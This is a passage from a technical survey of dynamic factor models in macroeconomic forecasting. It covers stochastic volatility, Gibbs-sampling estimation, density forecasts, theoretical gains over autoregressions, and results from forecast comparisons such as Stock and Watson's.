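Stochastic volatility was hard to estimate because each period has its own unobserved variance, which scales the shock instead of adding to it, so the Kalman filter cannot be applied directly. Kim, Shephard and Chib (1998), in *Stochastic Volatility*, solved this problem for a single series with a method that draws the whole path of volatilities at once.

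Macroeconomists used the idea to study the high inflation of the 1970s and the calmer decades that followed. Cogley and Sargent (2003), in *Drifts and Volatilities*, fitted a small vector autoregression to postwar US data and let both its coefficients and its shock variances drift. The variances were substantially larger in the late 1970s than at other times. Primiceri (2002), in *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy*, let the full covariance matrix of the shocks change, so both the sizes of the shocks and the relations between them could vary. These models included only a few variables, because each additional series added many more drifting coefficients.

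A factor model avoids much of that growth. In *Dynamic Factor Models with Time-Varying Parameters*, Del Negro and Otrok (2008) put stochastic volatility into both the factor shocks and the idiosyncratic shocks and let the loadings drift. They applied the model to output growth in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2005. Volatility fell significantly in 14 of them, but at different times. Most of the decline came in the 1980s in the United States and mainly in the 1990s in Germany, and it was largely over by 1980 in Japan and France. A separate volatility path for each country can capture these differences, which a single break date for all countries would miss.

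Later papers applied the model to short-term GDP forecasting. Marcellino, Porqueddu and Venditti (2015), in *Short-Term GDP Forecasting With a Mixed-Frequency Dynamic Factor Model With Stochastic Volatility*, combined monthly and quarterly euro area data. Some authors credit them with introducing time-varying volatility to DFMs, but Del Negro and Otrok had circulated a first draft of their paper in 2003.

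### Variants of the model

**Stochastic volatility in the factor shocks.** Because $\Sigma_f$ is constant in the benchmark, higher idiosyncratic volatility makes series move together less, whereas in a recession many series tend to fall together. Suppose two series both have a loading of 0.6 on a factor with shock variance 0.2. The common part of each forecast error has variance 0.6² × 0.2 = 0.072. If each series has an idiosyncratic shock variance of 0.25, the correlation between the two errors is 0.072/0.322 = 0.22. If the idiosyncratic variance rises to 1, the correlation drops to 0.07. Giving the factor shocks stochastic volatility fixes this by letting the common variance rise too. If both variances quadruple, the correlation stays at 0.22.

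The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses this version to estimate current GDP growth. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) explains how the model uses the data to distinguish the two kinds of volatility. Larger errors in a single series raise the estimated volatility of that series, while larger errors across related series raise the estimated volatility of their factor.

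A strike may cut car production for one month and leave it normal the next. The growth rate then has two outliers, a large fall followed by an equally large rise. A random walk in volatility handles these badly because volatility that has risen to fit them can only drift back down, so forecast ranges stay too wide after the strike is over.

One way to handle extreme months is to draw the shocks from a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. A normal shock exceeds four standard deviations about once in 16,000 draws, while a Student-t shock with five degrees of freedom exceeds four times its scale about once in a hundred. In practice, the forecaster keeps the normal distribution and multiplies the variance of each shock by its own random number. An extreme month then gets a large multiplier, so the volatility path can stay smooth.

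Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2023), in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, add Student-t outliers to the level of each series, so their model automatically reproduces the fall and rebound caused by a strike. A very large surprise can move the factor estimate less than a moderate one, because it is more likely to be an outlier. The New York Fed model instead multiplies a shock's standard deviation by a number between 2 and 5 on rare occasions. Hong (2023), in *Nowcasting Economic Activity with Fat Tails and Outliers*, compares two ways of adding outliers to the shock variances and finds that models with outliers forecast better than those without.

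**Drifting long-run growth.** At long horizons the forecast of a stationary model approaches a fixed average. US growth slowed around the early 2000s, so an average over many decades is too high for recent years. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues add a trend to the equations for output, income and consumption, and it follows a random walk:

$$g_t = g_{t-1} + \gamma \upsilon_t, \qquad \upsilon_t \sim N(0,1).$$

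They found that longer-horizon projections by professional forecasters and the Fed's policy committee had been too high for about a decade, and that the drifting trend removed this bias from their own model's forecasts. The New York Fed model has the same kind of trend.

In the benchmark, each series' volatility moves independently of the others. But in the 14 series that Carriero and colleagues studied, a single principal component explained about 70 percent of the variation in volatility, which suggests modelling volatility with factors too. *Bayesian Dynamic Factor Models for High-Dimensional Matrix-Valued Time Series* (Chan and Zhang, 2024) uses the simplest form, in which one time-varying number scales the variance of all idiosyncratic shocks together. This greatly reduces computation, but it means that when the variance of employment shocks doubles, the variance of interest-rate shocks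 must double too.

In Mumtaz and Velasco's new model, each series has its own loading on one or two common volatility factors, which evolve in the same vector autoregression as the ordinary factors. Volatility can then affect the expected value of a series as well as its spread. If volatility tends to rise when activity falls, the forecast distribution shifts down and widens at the same time, so its lower tail lengthens more than its upper tail. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) also makes volatility respond to the rest of the model. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) links volatility to the expected value more directly, by adding a multiple of the current shock standard deviation to the equation for each series.

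The main versions differ as follows.

| Model | Factor-shock variance | Idiosyncratic-shock variance | Outliers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark in Mumtaz and Velasco | Constant | Random walk for each series | None | None |
| Del Negro and Otrok | Random walk | Random walk for each series | None | Loadings drift |
| Antolin-Diaz and colleagues | Random walk | Random walk for each series | Student-t, added to the level | Long-run growth drifts |
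| Almuzara and colleagues | Random walk | Random walk for each series | Rare multipliers from 2 to 5 | Long-run growth drifts |
| New model in Mumtaz and Velasco | Constant | Common volatility factors | Student-t | Volatility affects the mean |

### Estimating the model by Gibbs sampling

The benchmark has far more unknowns than an ordinary factor model. With one variance per series per quarter, a panel of 105 series from 1965 to mid-2025 (242 quarters) has 25,410 unobserved variances, in addition to the factors and coefficients. Maximum likelihood would require averaging over every possible path of these variances, and that average has no closed-form solution.

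Most researchers estimate the model with Bayesian methods. They start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different parameter values are before seeing the data, and combine it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posterior for all the unknowns together is too complicated to write down, but the posterior for one group of unknowns is often simple if the other groups are known.

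The Gibbs sampler starts from rough guesses and draws new values for one group of unknowns from that group's posterior, given the current values of everything else. It does the same for each remaining group, then repeats the cycle thousands of times. The draws eventually behave like draws from the joint posterior. For the benchmark, each cycle has five blocks.

**Factors.** Given the loadings, persistence coefficients and variances, the model is a state-space model with known parameters, so the Kalman filter applies. The complication is that the idiosyncratic components have memory, while the basic filter assumes errors that are independent over time. Subtracting $\rho_i$ times last period's equation from this period's removes the memory. With one lag,

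$$X_{it} - \rho_i X_{i,t-1} = B_i\,(f_t - \rho_i f_{t-1}) + \epsilon_{it}.$$

This step is called quasi-differencing. The hidden state then contains only the current and previous factors, which is four numbers for two factors, however many series there are. The alternative, which *sparseDFM* (2023) describes for a software package, includes the idiosyncratic components in the hidden state, which then has 107 numbers for 105 series and two factors.

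Quasi-differencing requires the previous period's value of each series, which is a problem when data are missing. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues therefore first run a small separate filter on each series to fill the gaps and remove outliers. These filters can run in parallel.

The filter uses each series' variance in each period, so a series gets less weight when its variance is high. Once the filter reaches the end of the sample, the sampler draws the last factor value, then the one before it given that draw, and so on back to the start. This gives one plausible path for the factors over the whole sample.

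**Loadings.** With the factors in hand, each loading comes from a regression of the quasi-differenced series on the quasi-differenced factors. The shock variance still changes over time, so the sampler divides both sides by its current standard deviation:

$$\frac{X_{it}-\rho_i X_{i,t-1}}{\sqrt{\omega_{it}}} = B_i\,\frac{f_t-\rho_i f_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\omega_{it}}} + \tilde v_{it}, \qquad \tilde v_{it}\sim N(0,1).$$

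The effect is to weight each observation by $1/\omega_{it}$. Here is an invented example with three quarters, after quasi-differencing.

| Quarter | Factor | Series | Shock variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 4 | 0.25 |

An unweighted regression gives a loading of (0.6 + 0.5 + 6)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 1.18, and the volatile third quarter accounts for most of it. The weighted regression gives (2.4 + 2 + 1.5)/(4 + 4 + 1) = 0.66, with a standard deviation of 1/√9 = 0.33. A prior centred on 0.9 with variance 1 works like an extra observation and moves the centre to (5.9 + 0.9)/10 = 0.68. The sampler then draws the loading at random from the resulting normal distribution instead of using its centre, so later steps reflect the uncertainty about the loading.

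The sampler also needs a rule to fix the sign and scale of the factors. If the sign of a factor flipped halfway through the run, the average of the draws would be close to zero. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (2025) sets the loading of GDP to one. Del Negro and Otrok set the scale by fixing the starting level of the factor's volatility, and found that the sign did not flip in their application.

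**Autoregressive coefficients.** Subtracting $B_i f_t$ from $X_{it}$ gives the idiosyncratic component. The sampler regresses this component on its own lags, again weighting each period by $1/\omega_{it}$, and draws $\rho_i$ from the resulting normal distribution. It does this one series at a time, because the idiosyncratic shocks are independent across series given the factors. The computation for both the loadings and the autoregressive coefficients therefore grows in proportion to the number of series.

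**Volatility paths.** The sampler can now compute every shock $\epsilon_{it}$. Each one is the current standard deviation times a standard normal draw $z_{it}$, so squaring it and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \epsilon_{it}^2 = \log \omega_{it} + \log z_{it}^2.$$

This is another state-space model, in which $\log\omega_{it}$ is the hidden state and $\log z_{it}^2$ is the noise. The noise has a mean of −1.27 and a variance of 4.93. It is not normal and has a long left tail, because $\log z_{it}^2$ is very negative when $z_{it}$ is close to zero.

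Kim and colleagues approximate this distribution with a mixture of several normal distributions. For each period, the sampler draws which of the normals the noise came from. Given those draws, the noise is normal, so the sampler can use the Kalman filter and the backward pass to draw the whole volatility path. Researchers add a tiny constant to each squared shock because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

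A single squared shock is a poor measure of the variance, because the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 in logarithms, so one quarter's reading is typically off by a factor of about nine. The estimate therefore has to pool many neighbouring quarters, and $q_i$ determines how many. A small $q_i$ gives a smooth path that reacts slowly, while a large one gives a path that follows every big shock.

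The sampler estimates $q_i$ from the squared changes in the path it has just drawn, combined with a prior that usually favours small values. Under Del Negro and Otrok's prior, the standard deviation of the shocks changes by about 2.5 percent a quarter, which adds up to a typical change of roughly a third over their 36-year sample. They gave this prior as much weight as the whole sample to discourage large movements in volatility, but still found that volatility fell in most countries.

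**Factor dynamics.** The last block regresses the factors on their own lags to obtain $\mu$, $\Phi_j$ and $\Sigma_f$. The prior typically shrinks coefficients on distant lags toward zero. The sampler in *Tracking the economy at high frequency* also discards any draw of the coefficients that would make the factor grow without limit. If the factor shocks have stochastic volatility, the regression gives less weight to periods with higher variance, and the sampler draws the factors' volatility the same way it does for the idiosyncratic shocks.

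Del Negro and Otrok ran 22,000 cycles and discarded the first 2,000, which still depend on the starting guesses. They also repeated the run several times and compared the results. Even a run that looks stable can be wrong if the steps come in the wrong order. *Time-Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy*, a corrigendum to Primiceri's paper of almost the same title, corrected an error of this kind in a widely used algorithm. The algorithm must draw the other parameters first, then which normal each shock came from, and then immediately the volatilities. The correction also applies to factor models.

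When volatility factors and ordinary factors share one vector autoregression, as in Mumtaz and Velasco's new model, the hidden state affects the data both directly and through the shock variance. The Kalman filter no longer works in this case, so they use a particle method, which tracks many candidate paths and keeps the ones that fit the data best.

### From posterior draws to a density forecast

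Each retained cycle of the sampler contains a complete set of parameters, the latest factors, the latest idiosyncratic components and the latest volatilities. To forecast from it, a researcher simulates one possible future:

1. Draw $\xi_{i,T+1}$ and update the log variance of each series.
2. Draw the factor shock and compute next quarter's factors from their autoregression.
3. Draw each idiosyncratic shock with its new variance and compute next quarter's idiosyncratic components.
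4. Add $B_i f_{T+1}$ and $v_{i,T+1}$ to get next quarter's value for each series, and repeat for later quarters.

Doing this for 20,000 retained cycles gives 20,000 simulated values for every series and horizon. Their average is the point forecast, and their 5th and 95th percentiles bound the 90 percent interval. The simulated values reflect uncertainty about the parameters, factors, volatilities and future shocks. To forecast growth over a year, the researcher adds the four quarterly growth rates within each simulated future before taking percentiles, which preserves the correlation between quarters.

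For one series and one factor, the calculation is short enough to do by hand if we treat the parameters and current volatility as known and hold volatility constant. Suppose that the loading is 0.6, the factor's persistence is 0.8 and its shock variance is 0.2. The factor is now at −2, deep in a recession. The idiosyncratic component is now at 0.5 and has a persistence of 0.3. The point forecast for the next quarter, in standardised units, is

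$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times 0.5 = -0.96 + 0.15 = -0.81.$$

The forecast error has two sources. The factor shock contributes 0.6² × 0.2 = 0.072 to the variance, and the idiosyncratic shock contributes $\omega$. The 90 percent interval is therefore

$$-0.81 \pm 1.645\,\sqrt{0.072 + \omega}.$$

The interval runs from −1.74 to 0.12 in a calm period with $\omega = 0.25$, and from −2.51 to 0.89 in a turbulent one with $\omega = 1$. The point forecast is the same in both, but the chance of a value below −2 is about 2 percent in the calm period and 13 percent in the turbulent one. The next table extends the calculation to longer horizons.

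| Quarters ahead | Point forecast | 90% interval, ω = 0.25 | 90% interval, ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.81 | −1.74 to 0.12 | −2.51 to 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.72 | −1.75 to 0.30 | −2.53 to 1.08 |
| 4 | −0.49 | −1.58 to 0.61 | −2.34 to 1.36 |
| 8 | −0.20 | −1.33 to 0.93 | −2.07 to 1.67 |

The forecast returns toward the series' average of zero as the recession fades. The intervals widen with the horizon, but the difference between calm and turbulent periods stays large. If volatility kept drifting, the distributions at longer horizons would also have fatter tails, because some simulated futures would end up much more volatile than others.

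### Why volatility changes the spread more than the centre

For given parameters and current factors, the point forecast does not depend on the variance $\omega$, because future shocks average zero whether they are large or small. Stochastic volatility does change the width of the forecast interval, which here is 1.87 in the calm period and 3.41 in the turbulent one.

A model with constant variance uses the same interval width in calm and turbulent quarters. Suppose half of all quarters are calm and half are turbulent. The estimate of $\omega$ is then about 0.625, and the interval runs from −2.18 to 0.56. That interval contains 98 percent of outcomes in calm quarters and only 82 percent in turbulent ones. Its coverage averages 90 percent, so a check over the whole sample would not reveal that it is too wide in calm quarters and too narrow in turbulent ones.

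Carriero and colleagues likewise call constant variance a mild assumption for point forecasts but a strong one for density forecasts.

Volatility can still move the centre of the forecast a little, because it changes how much weight the model gives to each piece of data. Part of this happens in estimation. In the three-quarter example, weighting moved the loading from 1.18 to 0.66, but so short a sample is an extreme case. When the variance changes over time, an unweighted regression is still right on average but less precise. This loss of precision matters less as the sample grows, and with 200 quarters the weighted and unweighted estimates are usually much closer. But however long the sample is, the constant-variance interval stays too wide in calm quarters and too narrow in turbulent ones.

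Volatility also affects how the model responds to new data. In the example, if the forecaster knows last quarter's factor exactly and the only new release is this series, one unit below forecast, the filter divides the surprise between the factor, which is persistent, and the idiosyncratic component, which fades quickly. The share attributed to the common component is $0.072/(0.072+\omega)$.

If $\omega = 0.25$, the common part's share is 22 percent, and the forecast for next quarter falls by 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.41. If $\omega = 1$, the share is only 7 percent, and the forecast falls by 0.33. The centre of the forecast interval therefore differs by 0.08 between the two cases, while the width differs by 1.54.

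Stochastic volatility in the factor shocks has the opposite effect. If the factor's shock variance rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while $\omega$ stays at 0.25, the model attributes more than half of the surprise to the common part, and the forecast falls by 0.57. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues derive the same result for the general model, where the estimate of the common factor responds more to every release when the factor becomes more volatile, and less to a single series when that series becomes noisier.

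How much these shifts improve point forecasts varies across studies. Marcellino, Porqueddu and Venditti found that adding stochastic volatility improved both point and density forecasts of euro-area GDP. Mumtaz and Velasco, whose benchmark already has series-specific volatility, found that adding common volatility factors improved density forecasts but had almost no effect on point forecasts.

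## Theory and simulation: when common factors should improve on an autoregression

An autoregression predicts a series from its persistence, the tendency of high values to follow high values. It estimates one pattern of persistence for the whole series, while a dynamic factor model can let the common and idiosyncratic parts fade at different speeds. An example with one factor can be solved exactly.

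### A series with two speeds

Let the target be $X_t = f_t + v_t$. The factor $f_t$ has persistence $\phi$ and shocks $u_t$, the idiosyncratic component $v_t$ has persistence $\delta$ and shocks $e_t$, and $f_t$ and $v_t$ each have variance 1. Suppose the forecaster observes the factor and knows every coefficient, which is the best case for a factor model.

If the two parts are equally persistent, so that $\delta = \phi$, then

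$$X_{t+1} = \phi f_t + \phi v_t + u_{t+1} + e_{t+1} = \phi X_t + (u_{t+1} + e_{t+1}).$$

If the factor and the idiosyncratic component are AR(1) processes with the same coefficient, the series is itself an AR(1). Knowing how much of today's value comes from the factor then does not improve the forecast at any horizon, because both components decay at the same rate. A factor can therefore explain most of the movement in a series without improving its forecast.

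Now suppose the factor has persistence 0.9, the idiosyncratic component has persistence 0, and the latest value of the series is 2. The best forecast is 1.8 if that value comes entirely from the factor and 0 if it is entirely idiosyncratic. The AR(1) does not separate the two components. Its coefficient is 0.45, the average of the two persistences, so it forecasts 0.9 in both cases.

The forecaster who knows the factor has an error variance of 0.19 + 1 = 1.19. The AR(1) has 2 × (1 − 0.45²) = 1.595, so the RMSFE ratio is √(1.19/1.595) = 0.86. For any two persistences, knowing the factor reduces the error variance of the AR(1) by

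$$\frac{(\phi-\delta)^2}{2}.$$

The gain shrinks quickly as the persistences get closer. If the idiosyncratic persistence is 0.6 instead of 0, the reduction falls from 0.405 to 0.045 and the ratio rises to 0.97.

An AR(1) is not the best forecast that uses only the series' own past. Several high values in a row are more likely to come from the persistent factor than from noise, so extra lags help. The best such forecast comes from a Kalman filter applied to the series alone. The variance $P$ of its factor prediction settles where

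$$P = 0.81\,\frac{P}{P+1} + 0.19,$$

which simplifies to $P^2 = 0.19$, or $P = 0.436$. The error variance is then about 1.44, and an AR(4) comes within 0.01 of it. Against this benchmark the ratio is 0.91. About 40 percent of the factor model's advantage over the AR(1) was available from the series' own earlier values, so a study that uses a one-lag benchmark can credit the factors with a gain that belongs to the missing lags.

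*Forecasting with Nonstationary Dynamic Factor Models* (Peña and Poncela, 2000) derives the expected gain of a one-factor model over univariate models and proves that it is substantial in some cases.

### The effect of the horizon

Twelve months ahead, only 0.9¹² = 0.28 of today's factor remains. The error variance is 1.92 with a known factor and 1.96 for a direct AR(1), so the RMSFE ratio is 0.99. The result is quite different for average growth over the next $h$ months, which many studies forecast, including McCracken and Ng. The table gives RMSFE ratios for both targets, still with a known factor.

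| Months ahead (h) | Value in month h, against direct AR(1) | Value in month h, against best univariate forecast | Average of months 1 to h, against direct AR(1) | Average of months 1 to h, against best univariate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Averaging over twelve months cuts the variance of the idiosyncratic part from 1 to 0.08, because its monthly values are independent, while the factor's average keeps a variance of 0.69. Most of the remaining variation therefore comes from the factor, which is still quite predictable over the first few months. A "twelve-month-ahead" forecast can mean a forecast of the twelfth month alone or of the twelve-month average, and in the same economy the gain is 1 percent for the single month and 12 percent for the average.

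### Gains without a difference in persistence

The example assumes that the series responds to the factor immediately. If it responds a month late, so that $X_t = f_{t-1} + v_t$, the factor helps even when neither component is persistent. The series' own past then doesn't help predict it, and the AR(1) has an error variance of 2. A forecaster who sees this month's factor knows one of the two components of next month's value and has an error variance of 1, which gives a root mean squared error ratio of 0.71. Factors that lead the target are therefore a second, and potentially larger, source of gains.

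If the idiosyncratic component is the persistent one, with persistence 0.9 against 0 for the factor, a model that tracks both has the same advantage as before. A model that treats the idiosyncratic component as pure noise can only forecast the mean, and its RMSFE is 12 percent higher than the AR(1)'s. For the same reason, *Factor Models with Sparse VAR Idiosyncratic Components* (2021) criticises forecasting methods that drop this component. It goes beyond separate autoregressions by letting the idiosyncratic components predict one another through a large VAR with most coefficients set to zero.

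### The cost of estimation

Real forecasters have to estimate both the factor and the coefficients. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, split the difference in error variance between a factor-augmented autoregression and an AR(p) into two terms:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{estimated}} - \sigma^2_{\text{AR}} = \bigl(\sigma^2_{\text{estimated}} - \sigma^2_{\text{known}}\bigr) + \bigl(\sigma^2_{\text{known}} - \sigma^2_{\text{AR}}\bigr).$$

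The second term compares a known factor with no factor. It cannot be positive, because the forecaster could always give the factor a coefficient of zero. The first term is the loss in accuracy from using an estimate, and it can outweigh the second.

In the one-factor example, suppose the forecaster estimates the factor by averaging $N$ other series, each with a loading of one and an independent idiosyncratic variance of one, and predicts the target from this average and the target's latest value. With one other series the error variance is 1.46, slightly worse than the AR(4). It falls to 1.23 with 20 series and 1.20 with 100, against 1.19 for a known factor, so most of the gain comes from the first 20. If the idiosyncratic parts of the 100 series have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the error variance is 1.26, so the forecast is less accurate than with 20 independent series.

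As a rule of thumb, estimating $k$ extra coefficients from $T$ observations also raises the error variance by a fraction $k/T$. Six extra coefficients raise it by about 3 percent with 200 quarters of data and 10 percent with 60. With persistences of 0.9 and 0.6, a known factor lowers the error variance by only 5 percent, so with 60 quarters the factor model would forecast worse than the autoregression.

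How a factor forecast is constructed matters less when the forecaster knows the right model. Boivin and Ng (2005), in *Understanding and Comparing Factor-Based Forecasts*, favour regressing the target directly on the factors over forecasting the common and idiosyncratic parts separately, because the regression imposes fewer constraints that could be wrong. But in simulations of simple economies with known dynamics, they found that none of five methods was consistently best. Some did better at long horizons, especially with short samples.

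### What the consistency theorems promise

Stock and Watson prove that forecasts from estimated factors approach the accuracy of forecasts from the true factors as the number of series $N$ and the number of months $T$ grow. Doz and Fuleky state that the error in the estimated factors themselves shrinks in proportion to $1/\min(\sqrt{N},\sqrt{T})$. In a panel of 126 series and about 800 months, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 11 and $\sqrt{T}$ is about 28, so the number of series limits how precisely the factors are estimated.

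The theorem covers only the first term in Boivin and Ng's split, the error from estimating the factors. It does not establish whether the true factors predict anything that the series' own past does not. When persistence is equal, the factor forecast converges to the AR(1) forecast.

The theorem also gives no threshold above which correlation between the idiosyncratic parts is too high for a panel of a given size. Boivin and Ng measured this correlation in 147 monthly US series. After they removed six factors, the average absolute correlation between the remaining parts was about 0.1, and 115 of the series had a correlation above 0.5 with at least one other. The remaining parts of two stock price indexes had a correlation of 0.99.

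### Weak factors and unstable loadings

The standard theorems assume that each factor affects a good share of the series in the panel. A factor is weak if the sum of its squared loadings grows more slowly than the number of series. For example, a housing factor may affect only ten series in a panel of a hundred. Adding fifty interest rates and price indexes would provide no more information about housing, and the added noise would make the housing factor harder to estimate by principal components.

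Weak factors also complicate tests of equal forecast accuracy. Margaritella and Stauskas (2024), in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*, study tests by Jean-Yves Pitarakis for comparing nested models, whose forecasts can coincide and leave the usual test statistic with no variance. One version avoids this by averaging the two models' squared errors over slightly different stretches of the test period. Margaritella and Stauskas prove that the statistics still follow a normal distribution when the factors are estimated, provided that the loadings are at most moderately weak. They need this limit because the forecaster re-estimates the factors at every forecast date.

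Missing a weak factor may not hurt forecasts much. *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* (2024) points out that undetected factors remain in the idiosyncratic components. A DFM with autoregressive idiosyncratic components can still capture their persistence in each series separately, though it cannot pool the information across series.

Hartl (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Fractional Factor Models*, warns that differencing a series too many times shrinks its contribution to the panel's common variation toward zero, so the rules for choosing the number of factors are likely to miss a factor.

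Changes in the loadings can reduce accuracy more. Suppose the target's loading on the factor falls from 1 to 0 halfway through the sample, and the forecaster fits one regression to both halves. The estimated coefficients are 0.36 on the factor, which no longer matters after the break, and 0.18 on the target's latest value. After the break, the regression's error variance is 1.16, against 1.09 for an AR(1) fitted to the same data. The ratio of their root mean squared errors is 1.03, compared with 0.86 before the break for the same model with the correct coefficients.

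Principal components can estimate the factors well even when the coefficients of the forecasting equation are unstable. Doz and Fuleky review work by Stock and Watson on 110 quarterly US series with a possible break in 1984. About half of the series had unstable loadings, yet the full sample gave good factor estimates. The best forecasts came from estimating the factors on the whole sample and the forecasting equation only on the period in which its coefficients were stable.

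### Boivin and Ng on the size of the panel

Adding more series does not always give better factors. Boivin and Ng first illustrate this with an average. Twenty series with an idiosyncratic variance of 1 give an average with noise variance 1/20 = 0.05. Including each series twice leaves it at 0.05. Adding twenty new series with a variance of 4 instead raises it to (20 + 80)/40² = 0.0625, which makes the estimate worse.

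They then ran two sets of simulations. The first covered 12,150 configurations, simulated 1,000 times each. These configurations mixed "clean" series with noisy ones and with series whose idiosyncratic parts were correlated with the clean ones. More clean series improved the factors and the forecasts, and more correlated series made both worse. A few noisy series helped. By Boivin and Ng's fitted curve, noisy series do net harm once there are more than about 22 of them, but the simulations included at most 15, so this threshold is an extrapolation.

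The second set had two factors, which can be thought of as activity and prices, each with persistence 0.5. Of two equally predictable targets, one depended only on activity and the other only on prices. The error in the table is the squared gap between the forecast and the best possible forecast, relative to the size of the best possible forecast. A forecast that matches the best possible one scores 0, and always forecasting the mean would score 1.

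| Panel | Series | Factors extracted | Error, activity target | Error, price target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity series | 20 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| Activity and price series | 40 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.07 |
| Activity and price series | 40 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| The same plus 40 series weakly tied to prices | 80 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| The same plus 40 series weakly tied to prices | 80 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
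| All types, including 40 of pure noise | 140 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Forty informative series worked nearly as well as 140 when the forecaster extracted both factors. When the forecaster extracted only one, adding forty series weakly tied to prices pulled the estimated factor away from activity and raised the error for the activity target from 0.22 to 0.83. A forecaster can therefore lose a useful factor by adding series about something else. Adding series of pure noise did almost no harm.

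Every simulated economy had factors by design, with constant loadings, so these simulations measure how well principal components recover factors that exist. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Boivin and Ng forecast growth over the next twelve months for four real series, such as industrial production, and four price indexes, with test dates from 1971 to 1997. The table gives average errors relative to an AR(4).

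| Panel used to extract factors | Series | Real series | Price indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Without highly correlated series, chosen on the full sample | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Without highly correlated series, chosen again at each date | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Prices, money, interest rates and exchange rates | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Output, employment, trade and consumption | 60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

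The paper's best-known conclusion is that about 40 well-chosen series can match or beat 147. The table supports "match" more clearly than "beat". The 33-series panel does better on real series when the selection rule uses data from the whole period, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. When the rule uses only data available at the time, the panel is about equal on real series and worse on prices. The result also depends on how many factors are used to measure the correlations. With three factors instead of six, the 33 series selected on the full sample gave 0.94 for real series. Giving correlated series less weight was more reliable than dropping them. In the working-paper version, Boivin and Ng (2003) forecast each of the 147 series, and this weighting beat the unweighted factors for about 65 percent of them.

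In the last two rows, factors from the 60 real series added nothing to the forecasts of real series, which Boivin and Ng attribute to the four lags already in the equation, while factors from prices, money and interest rates cut the errors by more than a third. A one-factor example in which every series responds to the factor at once gives no reason to expect this reduction, but one with delayed responses does, if interest rates move before output. Theory can describe both economies, but it does not determine how long the delay is for a given series, how far apart the persistences are, or whether either will stay the same over the next decade.

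## Forecast contests across many series

Economists measure how much factors help forecast particular series by comparing factor forecasts with autoregressions in pseudo-out-of-sample tests. The gains are largest in tests that start in 1970 and much smaller in those that start after about 1985. Most of these studies report ratios of mean squared errors, which are converted to RMSFE ratios in the tables below.

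### Eight series from 1970 to 1998

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), Stock and Watson forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They extracted the factors from 215 monthly US series. Each month from January 1970, they used data up to that month to screen for outliers, re-estimate the factors and choose the numbers of factors and lags. The benchmark was a direct autoregression with up to six lags, chosen by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra coefficients heavily. The table gives RMSFE ratios for their most general model, which could include lags of both the factors and the target.

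| Target | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Personal income less transfers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Employment | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Consumer prices | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
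| Producer prices | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The factor model is more accurate in all 24 comparisons. For industrial production twelve months ahead, its typical error was about 3.7 percentage points of growth, compared with 4.9 for the autoregression.

These ratios are uncertain because forecasts of twelve-month growth overlap, so 29 years of monthly forecasts contain only about 29 separate twelve-month outcomes. At twelve months, only the gains for sales and consumer prices are at least two standard errors. But Stock and Watson also estimated the best weights for combining the factor forecast with the autoregressive one. The weight on the factor forecast ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight series, always more than three standard errors above zero, so the factors probably did contain information that the autoregression lacked.

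Stock and Watson also tried stronger benchmarks than the autoregression. One used eleven leading indicators, series that tend to turn before the economy does, to forecast real activity. It beat the general factor model for employment six months ahead, with a ratio of 0.87 against 0.97, but at 24 months it was worse than the autoregression for all four real series. Stock and Watson think the test overstates this benchmark's accuracy, because forecasters had picked the indicators for their performance over the previous two decades.

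### One factor for prices, two for real activity

Most of the gain came from very few factors. The next table gives twelve-month RMSFE ratios for models with a fixed number of factors plus lags of the target.

| Target | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Personal income less transfers | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
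| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Employment | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Consumer prices | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

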